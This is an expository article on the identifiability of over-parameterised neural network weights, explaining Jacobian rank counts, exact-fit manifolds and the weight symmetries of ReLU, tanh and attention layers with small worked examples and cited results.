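# Identifiability of over-parameterised neural networks, and how priors and regularisation select a parameter estimate

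## What it means to identify a network's parameters

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is a search for values that make the function reproduce a set of examples. A parameter is identifiable if observations could in principle determine its value. If it is not identifiable, an estimate is one of several values that fit the observations equally well. Neural network parameters are mostly not identifiable. Modern networks are also usually over-parameterised, which means they have more parameters than training examples, and such a network can fit its data exactly with infinitely many parameter settings.

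Training starts from random weights, so training the same network twice with different random seeds usually produces different final weights. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers from different seeds and reached distinct points in the space of weights, all with low loss (the measure of error that training reduces). They then built continuous paths between these points. For ResNet18, a standard image network, on the CIFAR-10 picture set, the training loss never rose above 0.006 along the path, compared with about 2.3 for an untrained network. Every point on that path is therefore another set of weights that fits the training data about as well. This makes it unclear whether the weights from either run can support claims that a certain connection is strong, that a certain neuron matters, or that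 the two networks learned the same thing.

### Network, likelihood and prior

A feedforward ReLU network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. Every layer except the last then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which replaces negative entries with zero. The units between the input and output are called hidden neurons. The parameters, written w, are all the weights and biases together, though people often call both "the weights".

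A network becomes a statistical model once it is combined with an assumption about noise. For numerical outputs, the usual assumption is y = f(x; w) + ε, where ε is Gaussian with variance σ². The likelihood is the probability density of the observed outputs, treated as a function of w with the data fixed. Its negative logarithm is, up to a constant, the sum of squared errors divided by 2σ², so the maximum likelihood estimate of w is also the least-squares estimate. If several weight settings fit the data exactly, they all have the same likelihood, and the maximum likelihood estimate is not unique.

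A prior is a probability distribution over w that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. Multiplying it by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, the distribution over w after seeing the data. Regularisation is anything added to the training objective, or more loosely to the training procedure, that favours some weights over others. Its most common form, weight decay, adds the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², which corresponds to a Gaussian prior. Both priors and regularisation can favour one exact fit over another, but neither adds data, and where the likelihood is flat the preference comes entirely from the prior or the penalty. In *On structural and practical identifiability*, a review for systems biology modellers, Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021) warn that an informative prior fixes the numerical problems that non-identifiable parameters cause in posterior sampling,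 but also hides their non-identifiability. They would therefore use one only when it is based on real prior knowledge.

### Two examples small enough to draw

The one-observation regression y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has no hidden layer. Its only observation is x = (1, 2) with y = 5, so an exact fit needs w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. This equation defines a line in the plane of weights, and (5, 0), (3, 1) and (−3, 4) all lie on it.

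The two-weight network f(x) = w₂·max(0, w₁x) has one hidden ReLU neuron and no biases. The only observation is x = 1, y = 1. If w₁ is zero or negative, the output at x = 1 is zero, so an exact fit requires w₁ > 0. The output is then w₁w₂, and the exact fits form the curve w₁w₂ = 1 with both weights positive, which includes the points (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (100, 0.01).

Each example has two parameters, one training point and an infinite exact-fit set (all weight settings that reproduce the training outputs exactly). The reason the set is infinite differs between the examples, and most of the rest of this section depends on that difference.

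### Three versions of the definition

Write p_w for the distribution of the data when the parameters are w. The statistical definition, which Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, apply to deep networks, is that a model is identifiable if

p_w = p_w′ implies w = w′.

A model's parameters are identifiable if any two parameter settings that produce the same distribution must be equal. Roeder and colleagues point out that a neural network cannot reasonably meet this condition, because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the list of parameters but not the function.

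Whether a model is identifiable depends on which inputs "the distribution of the data" covers. If x may be any point in the plane, two different weight settings of the regression give different distributions, so the model is identifiable. If x = (1, 2) is the only input ever observed, the model is not identifiable, because every point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 gives the same distribution. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022), in *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, stress the difference between identifying weights from a finite list of inputs and identifying them from the whole function. They also note that if the weights are globally identifiable from the training inputs, and a network of the same architecture generated the training outputs, the best fit is unique (up to the known symmetries), so any two runs that reach it will agree, whatever the seed or optimiser.

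Local identifiability is a weaker condition. It holds at w if some small neighbourhood of w contains no other setting that gives the same data. Swapping two dissimilar neurons moves the weights to a distant point, so it does not break local identifiability. Rescaling does break it, because in the two-weight network one can multiply w₁ by any c > 0 and divide w₂ by c, and with c close to 1 the new setting is arbitrarily close to the old one. Bona-Pellissier and his co-authors therefore allow for rescaling in their definition, which requires every nearby setting with the same outputs on the given inputs to be a rescaled copy. Whether a model is identifiable locally or globally can also depend on what one measures. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) gives a two-compartment model whose parameters are locally identifiable from observations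 of the peripheral compartment and globally identifiable from observations of the central one.

For networks, identifiability usually means identifiability "up to symmetry". A weight symmetry is a change of the weights that leaves the function unchanged for every input, such as the neuron swap or the rescaling above. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, call a setting of a ReLU network's weights identifiable if every other setting with the same function is a reordered and positively rescaled copy of it. They prove that every architecture whose input and hidden layers are at least two wide has an open set of such settings. The "most" in the title refers to architectures, and the open set may be a small part of the weight space. They also construct an open set of settings that have redundancy beyond reordering and rescaling, even though no neuron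 can be removed. A claim that a network is identifiable up to reordering and rescaling therefore needs to be checked at its particular weights.

The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives a stricter definition. A model is identifiable up to a group of symmetries only if, for every function it can compute, those symmetries can turn any setting that computes the function into any other. The two-weight network does not meet this definition. Rescaling can turn any setting into any other that computes the same non-zero function, but (0, 5) and (3, 0) both compute the zero function and no rescaling turns one into the other.

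An even weaker requirement is to identify only the learned features. Roeder and colleagues study a family of models that includes the language models BERT and GPT-2. They prove that if the possible outputs are varied enough, any two models in the family with the same output distributions have the same features up to an invertible linear map. The result does not cover individual weights.

### The data gap and the weight gap

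Non-identifiability refers to two problems. Different functions can fit the same finite data (the data gap), and different weights can produce the same function (the weight gap).

The regression has only a data gap. Knowing the whole function would determine both weights, since w₁ is its value at (1, 0) and w₂ is its value at (0, 1). The two-weight network has only a weight gap, because its one observation determines the function. Every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 gives the same function, max(0, x), so further observations such as (2, 2) or (−3, 0) would not rule out any of them.

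In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) call the set of weight settings that give the same outputs on a particular dataset the empirical fiber, and stress that it can be much larger than the set that gives the same outputs on all inputs. For example, if a neuron in a ReLU network outputs zero on a training input, its incoming weights can change without affecting the network's output on that input, as long as the neuron still outputs zero. The same change may alter the network's output on an input outside the training set.

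For networks that use the smooth function tanh in place of ReLU, a finite number of observations can close the data gap. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks* (Grohs and Trödler, 2026) shows that, for a fixed architecture with P parameters, exact outputs at almost any 2P + 1 inputs determine the function everywhere. The weights are still not unique, but for almost all settings they are determined up to reorderings and sign changes of hidden neurons. For example, a network with one input, ten hidden neurons and one output has 31 parameters, so 63 exact observations determine its function. About 3.7 billion weight settings (10! × 2¹⁰) compute that function, and further observations cannot rule out any of them.

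The theorem does not cover over-parameterised networks, because it needs more than twice as many inputs as parameters and these networks have fewer examples than parameters. With noisy outputs, the error in the function is at most a constant times the noise, but Grohs and Trödler warn that the constant can be large. They also cite an earlier result that no single finite set of inputs can distinguish all the functions of a shallow ReLU architecture, even after redundant neurons are excluded. In *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023) give a result for deep ReLU networks that assumes unlimited data. They suppose that the outputs were generated by a network of known architecture that meets a certain sufficient condition. Any network of that architecture with zero expected error then has the same weights, up to reordering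 and positive rescaling.

Fields that fit differential equations to measurements have long made a similar distinction. *Variational autoencoder for inference of nonlinear mixed effect models* (2026) defines structural identifiability as whether perfect, noise-free observations would determine the parameters, and practical identifiability as whether finite, noisy data do. The weight gap is a structural failure, while the data gap is a practical one that more data can close only if the data are informative. In the regression, a thousand repeats of the measurement at x = (1, 2) would average out the noise but still leave a line of parameter values that fit equally well. Adding a measurement at (2, 4) would also leave that line, but adding one at (1, 0) would reduce it to a single point.

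*Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) explains that better data can fix a practical failure of identifiability, but not a structural one unless the data record a new kind of output, which strictly speaking changes the model. For a network, this would mean recording the hidden neurons. In the two-weight network, recording the hidden activation at x = 1 would give w₁ directly.

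Agreement between training runs does not by itself show that a network's parameters are identifiable. *Variational autoencoder for inference of nonlinear mixed effect models* treats consistent convergence across runs as a sign of practical identifiability, but only after assuming structural identifiability. Without that assumption the inference fails, because a training procedure that always starts at the same point can return the same weights every time, even if other weights fit the data equally well. The Julia tutorial lists a related common mistake, which is to assume that an optimiser uniquely estimates parameters that the model's symmetries make interchangeable.

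### When non-uniqueness matters

Prediction does not always require identifiable parameters. Someone who only wants outputs from the two-weight network can use any point on the curve. Wieland and colleagues likewise allow that a model can, in special cases, predict precisely without identifiable parameters. All the candidate parameter values must give the same predictions on the inputs of interest. The regression meets this condition at x = (2, 4), where every exact fit predicts 10, but not at x = (1, 0), where the prediction is w₁, which can be any number.

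Equal test accuracy does not establish that two networks compute the same function. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites an earlier experiment that trained ResNet50 on ImageNet with 50 seeds, in which accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1% and a range of 0.5%. The paper itself measures certified robustness, which is roughly how often one can prove that small changes to the input do not change the network's answer. Across only ten seeds, certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8% and a range of 83%. The two experiments differ in more than the measure, so the ratio between their spreads means little.

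Non-uniqueness nearly always matters when the weights themselves are being studied. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived all the optimal weights of two-layer linear networks, which have no ReLU step. With one choice of these weights, the network does its task perfectly, but its hidden-layer responses to a set of items draw an elephant when plotted. A researcher who compared those responses to learn how the network organises the items would be studying an arbitrary choice. If only the optimal weights with the smallest sum of squares are allowed, the pattern of similarities between hidden responses is unique and depends only on the training data, though the individual responses are still determined only up to rotation and reflection.

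Averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function can produce a network that computes a different one. The settings (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) of the two-weight network both give f(1) = 1, but their average, (1.25, 1.25), gives f(1) = 1.5625. In the regression, the average of two exact fits is always another exact fit, because the set of exact fits contains the straight line through any two of its points.

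Pruning, the removal of weights that seem unimportant, has the same problem. At (100, 0.01) the second weight looks negligible, yet deleting it makes the function zero everywhere. In the regression, the second input looks irrelevant at (5, 0) and the first looks irrelevant at (0, 2.5), but both estimates fit the single observation equally well.

Non-identifiability most affects statements of uncertainty about a weight. In the regression, every value of w₁ can be paired with a w₂ that gives a perfect fit, so the data alone put no bounds on w₁, and Wieland and colleagues would assign it an infinite confidence interval. A Bayesian analysis with a proper prior produces a finite interval, but the likelihood is constant along the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, so the spread of the posterior in that direction comes from the prior alone.

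## Counting what the training data leave undetermined

In the one-observation regression, the weights that fit equally well form a line, and in the two-weight network they form a curve. We cannot draw the exact-fit set of a network with thousands of weights, but we can usually compute its dimension near a given solution from the rank of the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives.

### The Jacobian and its rank

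Suppose a network has d parameters and b outputs, and the training set has n inputs. The count takes four steps.

1. Run the network on all n inputs and stack the outputs into one vector with nb entries.
2. Differentiate every entry with respect to every parameter. This gives the Jacobian J, with nb rows and d columns.
3. Find the rank of J, the number of linearly independent rows.
4. Subtract the rank from d.

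A small step v in the weights changes the training outputs by about Jv. The steps with Jv = 0 leave every training output unchanged to first order. They form the null space of J, which has dimension d − rank(J). Any preference among these steps must therefore come from a prior or from the training procedure.

The rank of a matrix cannot exceed its number of rows, so rank(J) is at most nb and the null space has dimension at least d − nb. A network with one output and more parameters than training examples therefore has free directions. It has more than d − n of them if some rows of J are linear combinations of others.

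In *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024) build the matrix J by backpropagation, which is also used to compute gradients during training. Each backward pass computes one row, for one output on one input. They found that for large networks, computing the rank takes longer than building J. The computed rank also depends on a numerical tolerance, because rounding errors turn values that should be exactly zero into very small numbers.

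### Both examples by hand

In the regression, the output on the only input is w₁ + 2w₂. Its Jacobian, J = (1, 2), has rank 1, so 2 − 1 = 1 direction is free. That direction is (−2, 1), and one step along it goes from (5, 0) to (3, 1). Because the model is linear, the output stays at exactly 5 for a step of any length.

In the two-weight network, the output at x = 1 is w₁w₂ when w₁ is positive, so J = (w₂, w₁). At the weights (1, 1), J = (1, 1), which again has rank 1 and leaves one free direction, (1, −1). Moving in this direction keeps the output constant only to first order. A step of 0.1 leads to (1.1, 0.9), where the output is 0.99. To keep the output at 1, the weights have to follow the curve w₁w₂ = 1, whose tangent at (1, 1) is the free direction.

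The rank also shows which further inputs would help determine the parameters. In the regression, the input (2, 4) adds a multiple of the first row and leaves the rank at 1, while (1, 0) raises it to 2. In the two-weight network, every further input adds either a multiple of (w₂, w₁) or a row of zeros, so the rank stays at 1.

This gives a way to separate the data gap from the weight gap. Let r* be the largest rank that J can reach at the current weights for any choice of inputs. Then

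d − rank(J) = (r* − rank(J)) + (d − r*).

The first bracket counts the free directions that further inputs could remove, and the second counts those that no input can remove. The brackets equal 1 and 0 for the regression, and 0 and 1 for the two-weight network.

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues estimate r* by feeding random inputs to the network and computing the rank. They prove that, for almost all weights, the probability that the computed rank is below r* goes to zero as the number of random inputs grows. In a ReLU network, r* is at most d minus the number of hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron can be rescaled.

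### Cooper's theorem

The rank describes a single weight setting. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved a result about the whole exact-fit set. Suppose the network has one output that is a smooth function of its parameters, the n training inputs are distinct, and d is greater than n. Then for generic data the exact-fit set is either empty or a smooth manifold of dimension d − n. A manifold is a set that looks like flat space from close up, as a smooth curve looks like a line. "Generic" means that if the result fails for some training set, an arbitrarily small change to the target values makes it hold.

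The idea of the proof is that each training example imposes one equation, f(xᵢ; w) = yᵢ, which normally lowers the dimension of the set of exact fits by one. If J has rank n at every exact fit, the implicit function theorem shows that this set is smooth and has dimension d − n. Sard's theorem shows that the lists of target values for which J has lower rank at some exact fit have zero volume, so a tiny shift of the targets can avoid them.

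A small tanh network shows why the shift may be necessary. Take f(x) = w₂·tanh(w₁x) with the single observation x = 1, y = 0. The exact fits form two lines, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0. Because the lines cross at the origin, where the Jacobian J is (0, 0), their union is not a manifold. If the target changes from 0 to 0.001, the exact fits form two separate smooth curves, each of dimension 2 − 1 = 1.

The theorem allows the exact-fit set to be empty, but Cooper shows that it is non-empty if the last hidden layer has at least n neurons and the activation function is smooth, zero for negative inputs and increasing for positive ones. The construction projects the inputs onto a line on which they remain distinct, sorts them, and places one neuron's threshold just before each input. The first neuron then responds to every input, the second to every input except the first, and so on, so the output weights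 can be solved for one at a time. Exact fits probably exist with far fewer than n neurons in the last hidden layer, as *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) suggests. That paper also restates the theorem for b outputs, with dimension d − nb.

Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, count constraints instead of degrees of freedom. They define the intrinsic dimension of a solution set as the smallest k for which a random k-dimensional plane in weight space meets the set with probability one. For a linear model with D weights and one observation, the exact fits form a flat set of dimension D − 1. A random line almost surely crosses this set, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. Curved sets can have a larger intrinsic dimension. In the two-weight network, the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 and the lines close to it never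 meet the curve of exact fits, so the intrinsic dimension is 2, although the data impose only one constraint. The rank describes the exact-fit set near one point, not how far the set extends.

### ReLU networks need the rank itself

Cooper's theorem does not cover ReLU networks, because ReLU has a corner at zero. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove a local version for them. For almost all weights, the nearby settings with the same training outputs form a smooth manifold of dimension d − rank(J), and the rank depends on which neurons are active on which inputs. One of their examples is a network with a single hidden neuron and two biases,

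f(x) = w₂·max(0, w₁x + b₁) + b₂,

on the inputs 0, 1 and 2. It has four parameters and three inputs, so d − n is 1. The actual number of free directions is often higher.

| Inputs on which the neuron is active | Rank of J | Free directions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| Only 0, or only 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 |

When the neuron is inactive on every input, only b₂ affects the outputs. When it is active on every input, the three outputs lie on a straight line, so two numbers describe all three.

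Some ReLU networks do follow the simpler count. Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023) proved that, for one-dimensional inputs, most activation regions (sets of weights that share one pattern of active neurons) contain a high-dimensional set of global minima. Montúfar (2024) summarises the results for wide networks with one hidden layer and gives the codimension of this set, the number of dimensions that the data remove, as n.

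### What a full-rank Jacobian shows

"Full rank" can mean full row rank or full column rank. If the rank equals the number of rows, small changes to the weights can move the training outputs in any direction. This is the condition in Cooper's proof, and an over-parameterised network that meets it still has many exact fits. If the rank equals the number of columns, d, no direction is free, so all sufficiently close weight settings give different training outputs. Only full column rank supports a claim of identifiability, and a network with one output and fewer examples than parameters cannot have it.

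Even a Jacobian of rank d shows only that a parameter setting is locally unique. On the inputs 1 and 2, the network w₂·tanh(w₁x) has a Jacobian of rank 2 at (w₁, w₂) = (1, 2), so no other setting close to that one gives the same two outputs. But the setting (−1, −2) computes the same function, so it gives the same outputs too.

For tanh networks of any depth, Grohs and Trödler prove exactly which weight settings allow full column rank. Every hidden neuron must have at least one non-zero incoming weight and one non-zero outgoing weight, and no two neurons in a layer may have the same incoming weights and bias, up to a change of sign. Almost all weight settings satisfy these conditions. If two neurons in a layer have identical incoming weights and biases, raising an outgoing weight of the first and lowering the matching weight of the second by the same amount leaves the function unchanged,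 which gives a free direction.

A low rank does not always prove that other solutions exist nearby. For example, a model that outputs w³ with a target of 0 has only one solution, w = 0. The derivative there is zero, so the count still gives 1 − 0 = 1 free direction. *A Random Rule Model* (2026) excludes such cases by requiring the rank to have the same value r at all nearby settings. The settings with equal outputs then form a set of dimension exactly d − r. For ReLU networks, this condition holds at almost all weights.

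### Testing a particular network on a particular sample

*An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability* (Stock and Gribonval, 2021) gives conditions under which some finite set of inputs determines the weights of a deep ReLU network locally, up to rescaling. In 2022, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues turned this into a test for any given set of inputs.

The test first removes the rescaling freedom by fixing, for each hidden neuron, the outgoing weight with the largest absolute value. With h hidden neurons, this leaves d − h free parameters, and backpropagation gives the Jacobian with respect to them. If the Jacobian has rank d − h, the weights are locally identifiable from the sample, up to positive rescaling. In the two-weight network, fixing w₂ leaves only w₁ free. At (1, 1) the derivative with respect to w₁ is 1, so the rank is 1, which equals d − h, and the weights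 pass the test with a single observation.

If the rank is below d − h, the 2022 paper compares it with the rank of a second matrix, which records the paths through the network that are active on each input. If the two ranks are equal, the weights are not locally identifiable. Otherwise the test is inconclusive. The second matrix has a column for every path, usually far more columns than there are inputs, and the paper leaves open how to compute it efficiently. The 2024 result makes this step unnecessary for almost all weights, because a rank below d − h then means that the nearby settings with the same outputs form a set of more than h dimensions, and rescaling accounts for only h of them.

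A network can pass the test only if nb is at least d − h, but the 2024 experiments show that this is not enough. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers to classify 6,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. With ten outputs per image, the Jacobian has 60,000 rows. For networks with up to about 21,000 parameters, the rank was still below its maximum, and adding more than three times as many digit images hardly raised it. They concluded that the weights were not locally identifiable from digit images at all. When they used 40,000 images of random noise instead, the rank nearly always reached the maximum.

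One likely reason is that some pixels are black in every digit image. The weights leaving these pixels never affect an output on those images, so their columns in J are zero. In another experiment, adding strong noise to the training images raised the rank on those images close to its maximum, which fits this explanation.

The test also has to use the final weights, because training can change the rank. In one run with 25,720 parameters and 90 hidden neurons, the rank on 20,000 noise images was 25,630 early in training, the highest possible value. By the end it had fallen to 24,769, leaving 951 free directions, of which rescaling explains only 90.

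### Exact fits that disagree away from the data

Free directions affect predictions when they change the function between or beyond the training inputs. Suppose the training set contains only x = 0 and x = 1, both with target 0, and consider a ReLU network with three hidden neurons:

f(x) = c·[max(0, x − 0.25) − 2·max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, x − 0.75)].

This function is a triangular bump between 0.25 and 0.75 and zero everywhere else. It fits both observations exactly for every value of c, but its prediction at x = 0.5 is 0.25c, which is 0 for c = 0 and 100 for c = 400. An observation at 0.5 would rule out this bump, but a narrower one would still fit between two neighbouring inputs. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, use such bumps to prove that, for any finite set of inputs, networks with only three hidden neurons can agree on every input in the set and still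 differ elsewhere. They also prove that if the weights are bounded and the random sample is large enough, any network that agrees with the target network on the sample is probably close to it on average. The sample size in that theorem grows faster than the number of parameters, so the result is of little use for over-parameterised networks.

The best-known evidence that real networks have this much freedom comes from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images with random ones and trained standard networks on them. A version of the Inception network with 1,649,402 parameters reached 100% training accuracy on both the true and the random labels. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the true labels, without weight decay or data augmentation, and 9.78% after training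 on the random labels, about the same as guessing. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + p parameters can fit any labels on n distinct inputs with p coordinates each. For 50,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, that is 103,072 parameters.

These runs used different labels, so they do not directly compare two fits to the same data. A later experiment by Bona-Pellissier and colleagues comes closer. They gave random labels to between 0 and 4,500 of their 6,000 MNIST images and trained each network until it fitted every label. The other 1,500 images always kept their true labels, so every network fitted them exactly. The test error was 8% with no random labels and 73% with 4,500. Many very different functions therefore fit the same 1,500 images, and the good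 test results in ordinary training must depend on which exact fit the training finds. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) similarly interprets the original experiments as showing that the trained networks generalise well even though the class of functions they can learn is not simple.

### More data than parameters

A model's weights can be unidentifiable even when it has more training examples than parameters. Having d greater than nb guarantees free directions, but it is not necessary for them. For example, the two-weight network still has a free direction after a million observations. More generally, Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024) note in *Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality* that rescaling always gives an unregularised ReLU network infinitely many optimal solutions.

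Extra neurons add further freedom in the choice of parameters. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) considers two-layer networks with smooth activation functions and h more hidden neurons than the target function needs. Even with infinitely many data points covering the whole input space, the parameter settings that fit the data exactly form a connected union of flat sets, each of dimension at least h.

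Large language models often train on far more tokens (words or pieces of words) than they have parameters. For example, a model with 8 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens has 1,875 tokens per parameter. If each token counts as an example, this model is not over-parameterised, but its weights are still not identifiable. Language models use attention layers to combine information from different positions in a text. In the attention layers that Sarangi and colleagues analyse, the output depends on the query and key weight matrices only through their product. One can therefore multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and compensate in the key matrix without changing the output. If these matrices have 128 columns, each attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer) has 128² = 16,384 free directions, and a model with 1,000 heads has about 16 million. Some designs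 also rotate the queries and keys according to position, which permits fewer of these changes, but each head's value and output matrices also affect the result only through their product.

More data can determine more of the function. For a stack of attention layers with q parameters, Sarangi and colleagues prove that the outputs on almost any 2q + 1 inputs determine the function everywhere. The theorem does not cover the other components of a language model, and its inputs can be any lists of real numbers, whereas training text uses a fixed vocabulary and follows strong patterns. With such text, as with the MNIST images, some weights may have no effect on any training output.

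## Finding the weight symmetries of an architecture

Weight symmetries leave some directions free however many inputs a network receives. One can find most of these symmetries by inspecting the architecture layer by layer before training starts. Determining whether the list is complete is harder. For tanh networks, it is complete at almost all weights, but for deep ReLU networks, whether it is complete depends on the weights.

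### Symmetries of a hidden layer

Consider a network with one hidden layer of m neurons,

f(x) = W₂·σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where σ applies the activation function to each entry of a vector. Suppose that two invertible matrices A and B satisfy σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every vector z. Then replacing W₁ by AW₁, b₁ by Ab₁ and W₂ by W₂B⁻¹ leaves the function unchanged, because

W₂B⁻¹·σ(A(W₁x + b₁)) = W₂B⁻¹B·σ(W₁x + b₁) = W₂·σ(W₁x + b₁).

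Zhao and colleagues derive several of the symmetries in their survey from this rule. In a deeper network, the rule applies to each pair of adjacent layers. The task is therefore to find matrices that can pass through the activation function.

A permutation matrix P, which reorders the entries of a vector, always commutes with the activation function σ because σ treats every entry in the same way, so σ(Pz) = Pσ(z). Reordering the neurons of a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, is therefore a symmetry whenever the neurons share an activation function. A layer of m neurons has m! orderings, which is about 3.86 × 10²¹⁵ for width 128 (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026, *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*) and about 3.5 × 10¹¹⁶⁶ for width 512. If the neurons all differ, the reordered weights are isolated points in weight space, so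 they add no directions in which the weights can vary continuously without changing the network's function.

Tanh networks also have a sign symmetry, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Flipping the signs of a hidden neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Each neuron's signs can flip independently, so a layer of m neurons has 2ᵐ equivalent sign combinations.

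Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by any c > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged, because max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z). This adds one free direction per neuron. The factor has to be positive because max(0, −z) is not −max(0, z). ReLU6, which caps the output at 6, lacks this symmetry because the cap adds a second corner. With c = 2, the neuron reaches its cap at half the original input, and dividing its output by 2 lowers the cap to 3.

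If a layer has no activation function, every invertible m × m matrix passes through it, which gives m² free directions.

Image networks share weights across positions, which reduces the number of weight symmetries. A convolutional layer slides the same filters over an image, and each filter produces a grid of outputs called a channel. As Deng and colleagues explain, one can rescale or reorder whole channels but not single positions. A layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid has 65,536 outputs but only 64 independent scaling factors. Residual networks add the input of a block of layers to its output, so any rescaling of the input must also apply to the output. Only the channels inside the block have independent scaling factors.

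Batch normalisation and softmax, two common components, allow some weights to change without compensation elsewhere. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of each neuron's input over a batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation, so multiplying the neuron's incoming weights by a positive number does not affect the result. In practice this holds only approximately, because implementations add a small constant to the variance. Softmax turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, which stay the same if every score rises by the same amount. One can therefore add the same vector to the weights of every class, which gives 512 free directions if the last hidden layer has 512 neurons.

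### Symmetries of attention

An attention head computes a query W_Q·x from one position in a text and a key W_K·y from another, and scores the pair by their inner product:

(W_Q·x)ᵀ(W_K·y) = xᵀ·W_Qᵀ·W_K·y.

An attention head's scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_Qᵀ·W_K, so replacing W_Q by AW_Q and W_K by (Aᵀ)⁻¹W_K leaves them unchanged for any invertible matrix A. With head size 64, this gives 64² = 4,096 free directions per head, and the product of the output and value matrices, W_O·W_V, similarly gives another 4,096. Reordering the heads within a layer, along with their weights, also leaves the layer's output unchanged.

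Rotary position encoding, which many language models use, removes most of the freedom between query and key. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score becomes xᵀ·W_Qᵀ·R(τ)·W_K·y, where R(τ) is the rotation for a distance τ between the two positions.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives which changes to W_Q and W_K still preserve every score. Multiplying W_Q by Λ and W_K by Λ′ does so only if ΛᵀR(τ)Λ′ = R(τ) for all τ. Setting τ = 0 gives Λ′ = (Λᵀ)⁻¹, as before. Substituting this back shows that Λ′ must also commute with every R(τ), which means it can only rotate and stretch each coordinate pair separately. A head of size 64 has 32 pairs, each with one angle and one stretching factor, so 64 of the 4,096 free directions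 remain.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) likewise finds that rotary encoding leaves a much smaller group of symmetries between query and key, and shows that it does not affect the freedom between value and output. A head of size 64 therefore has 64 + 4,096 = 4,160 free directions with rotary encoding, compared with 8,192 without it.

| Part of the network | Change that preserves the function | Equivalent settings or free directions |
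|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer, m neurons | Reorder the neurons | m! settings |
| Tanh layer, m neurons | Flip a neuron's signs | 2ᵐ settings |
| ReLU layer, m neurons | Scale in by c > 0, out by 1/c | m directions |
| Layer without activation, m neurons | Insert an invertible matrix and its inverse | m² directions |
| Batch normalisation, m neurons | Scale incoming weights by c > 0 | m directions |
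| Softmax on m features | Add one vector to every class's weights | m directions |
| Query and key, head size s | Insert an invertible matrix and its inverse | s² directions, or s with rotary encoding |
| Value and output, head size s | Insert an invertible matrix and its inverse | s² directions |
| Attention layer, k heads | Reorder the heads | k! settings |

### Symmetries of all networks and of one network

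Each symmetry in this table preserves the network's function at every weight setting. Deng and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks, every quasianalytic map of the whole weight space with this property is a reordering combined with positive rescaling. Quasianalytic maps are smooth maps whose Taylor series at any one point determines them everywhere. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with at least two channels in every hidden layer. For tanh networks, Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, cites a similar theorem from 1993 that reorderings and sign flips generate all analytic symmetries.

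These theorems do not show that a particular network has no other equivalents. For example, if all of a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the function. The theorems leave out this freedom because a map that changed the incoming weights only at such settings would not be continuous. Interpreting a particular estimate requires knowing every setting that computes the same function, which is the question the identifiability theorems address.

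### Theorems for tanh networks

Sussmann proved the basic result in 1992 for networks with one hidden layer. In the notation of Farrugia-Roberts, slightly adapted, a network with one input and one output computes

f(x) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ·tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ).

The network is reducible if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. Some aᵢ is zero, so the neuron has no effect.
2. Some bᵢ is zero, so the neuron only adds a constant.
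3. Two neurons have the same bᵢ and the same cᵢ.
4. Two neurons have opposite bᵢ and opposite cᵢ.

If none of these conditions holds, reordering neurons and flipping signs are the only ways to get another setting with the same function. Sussmann also showed that a network is reducible exactly when fewer neurons could compute its function. Since each condition requires an exact equality, almost all settings are irreducible.

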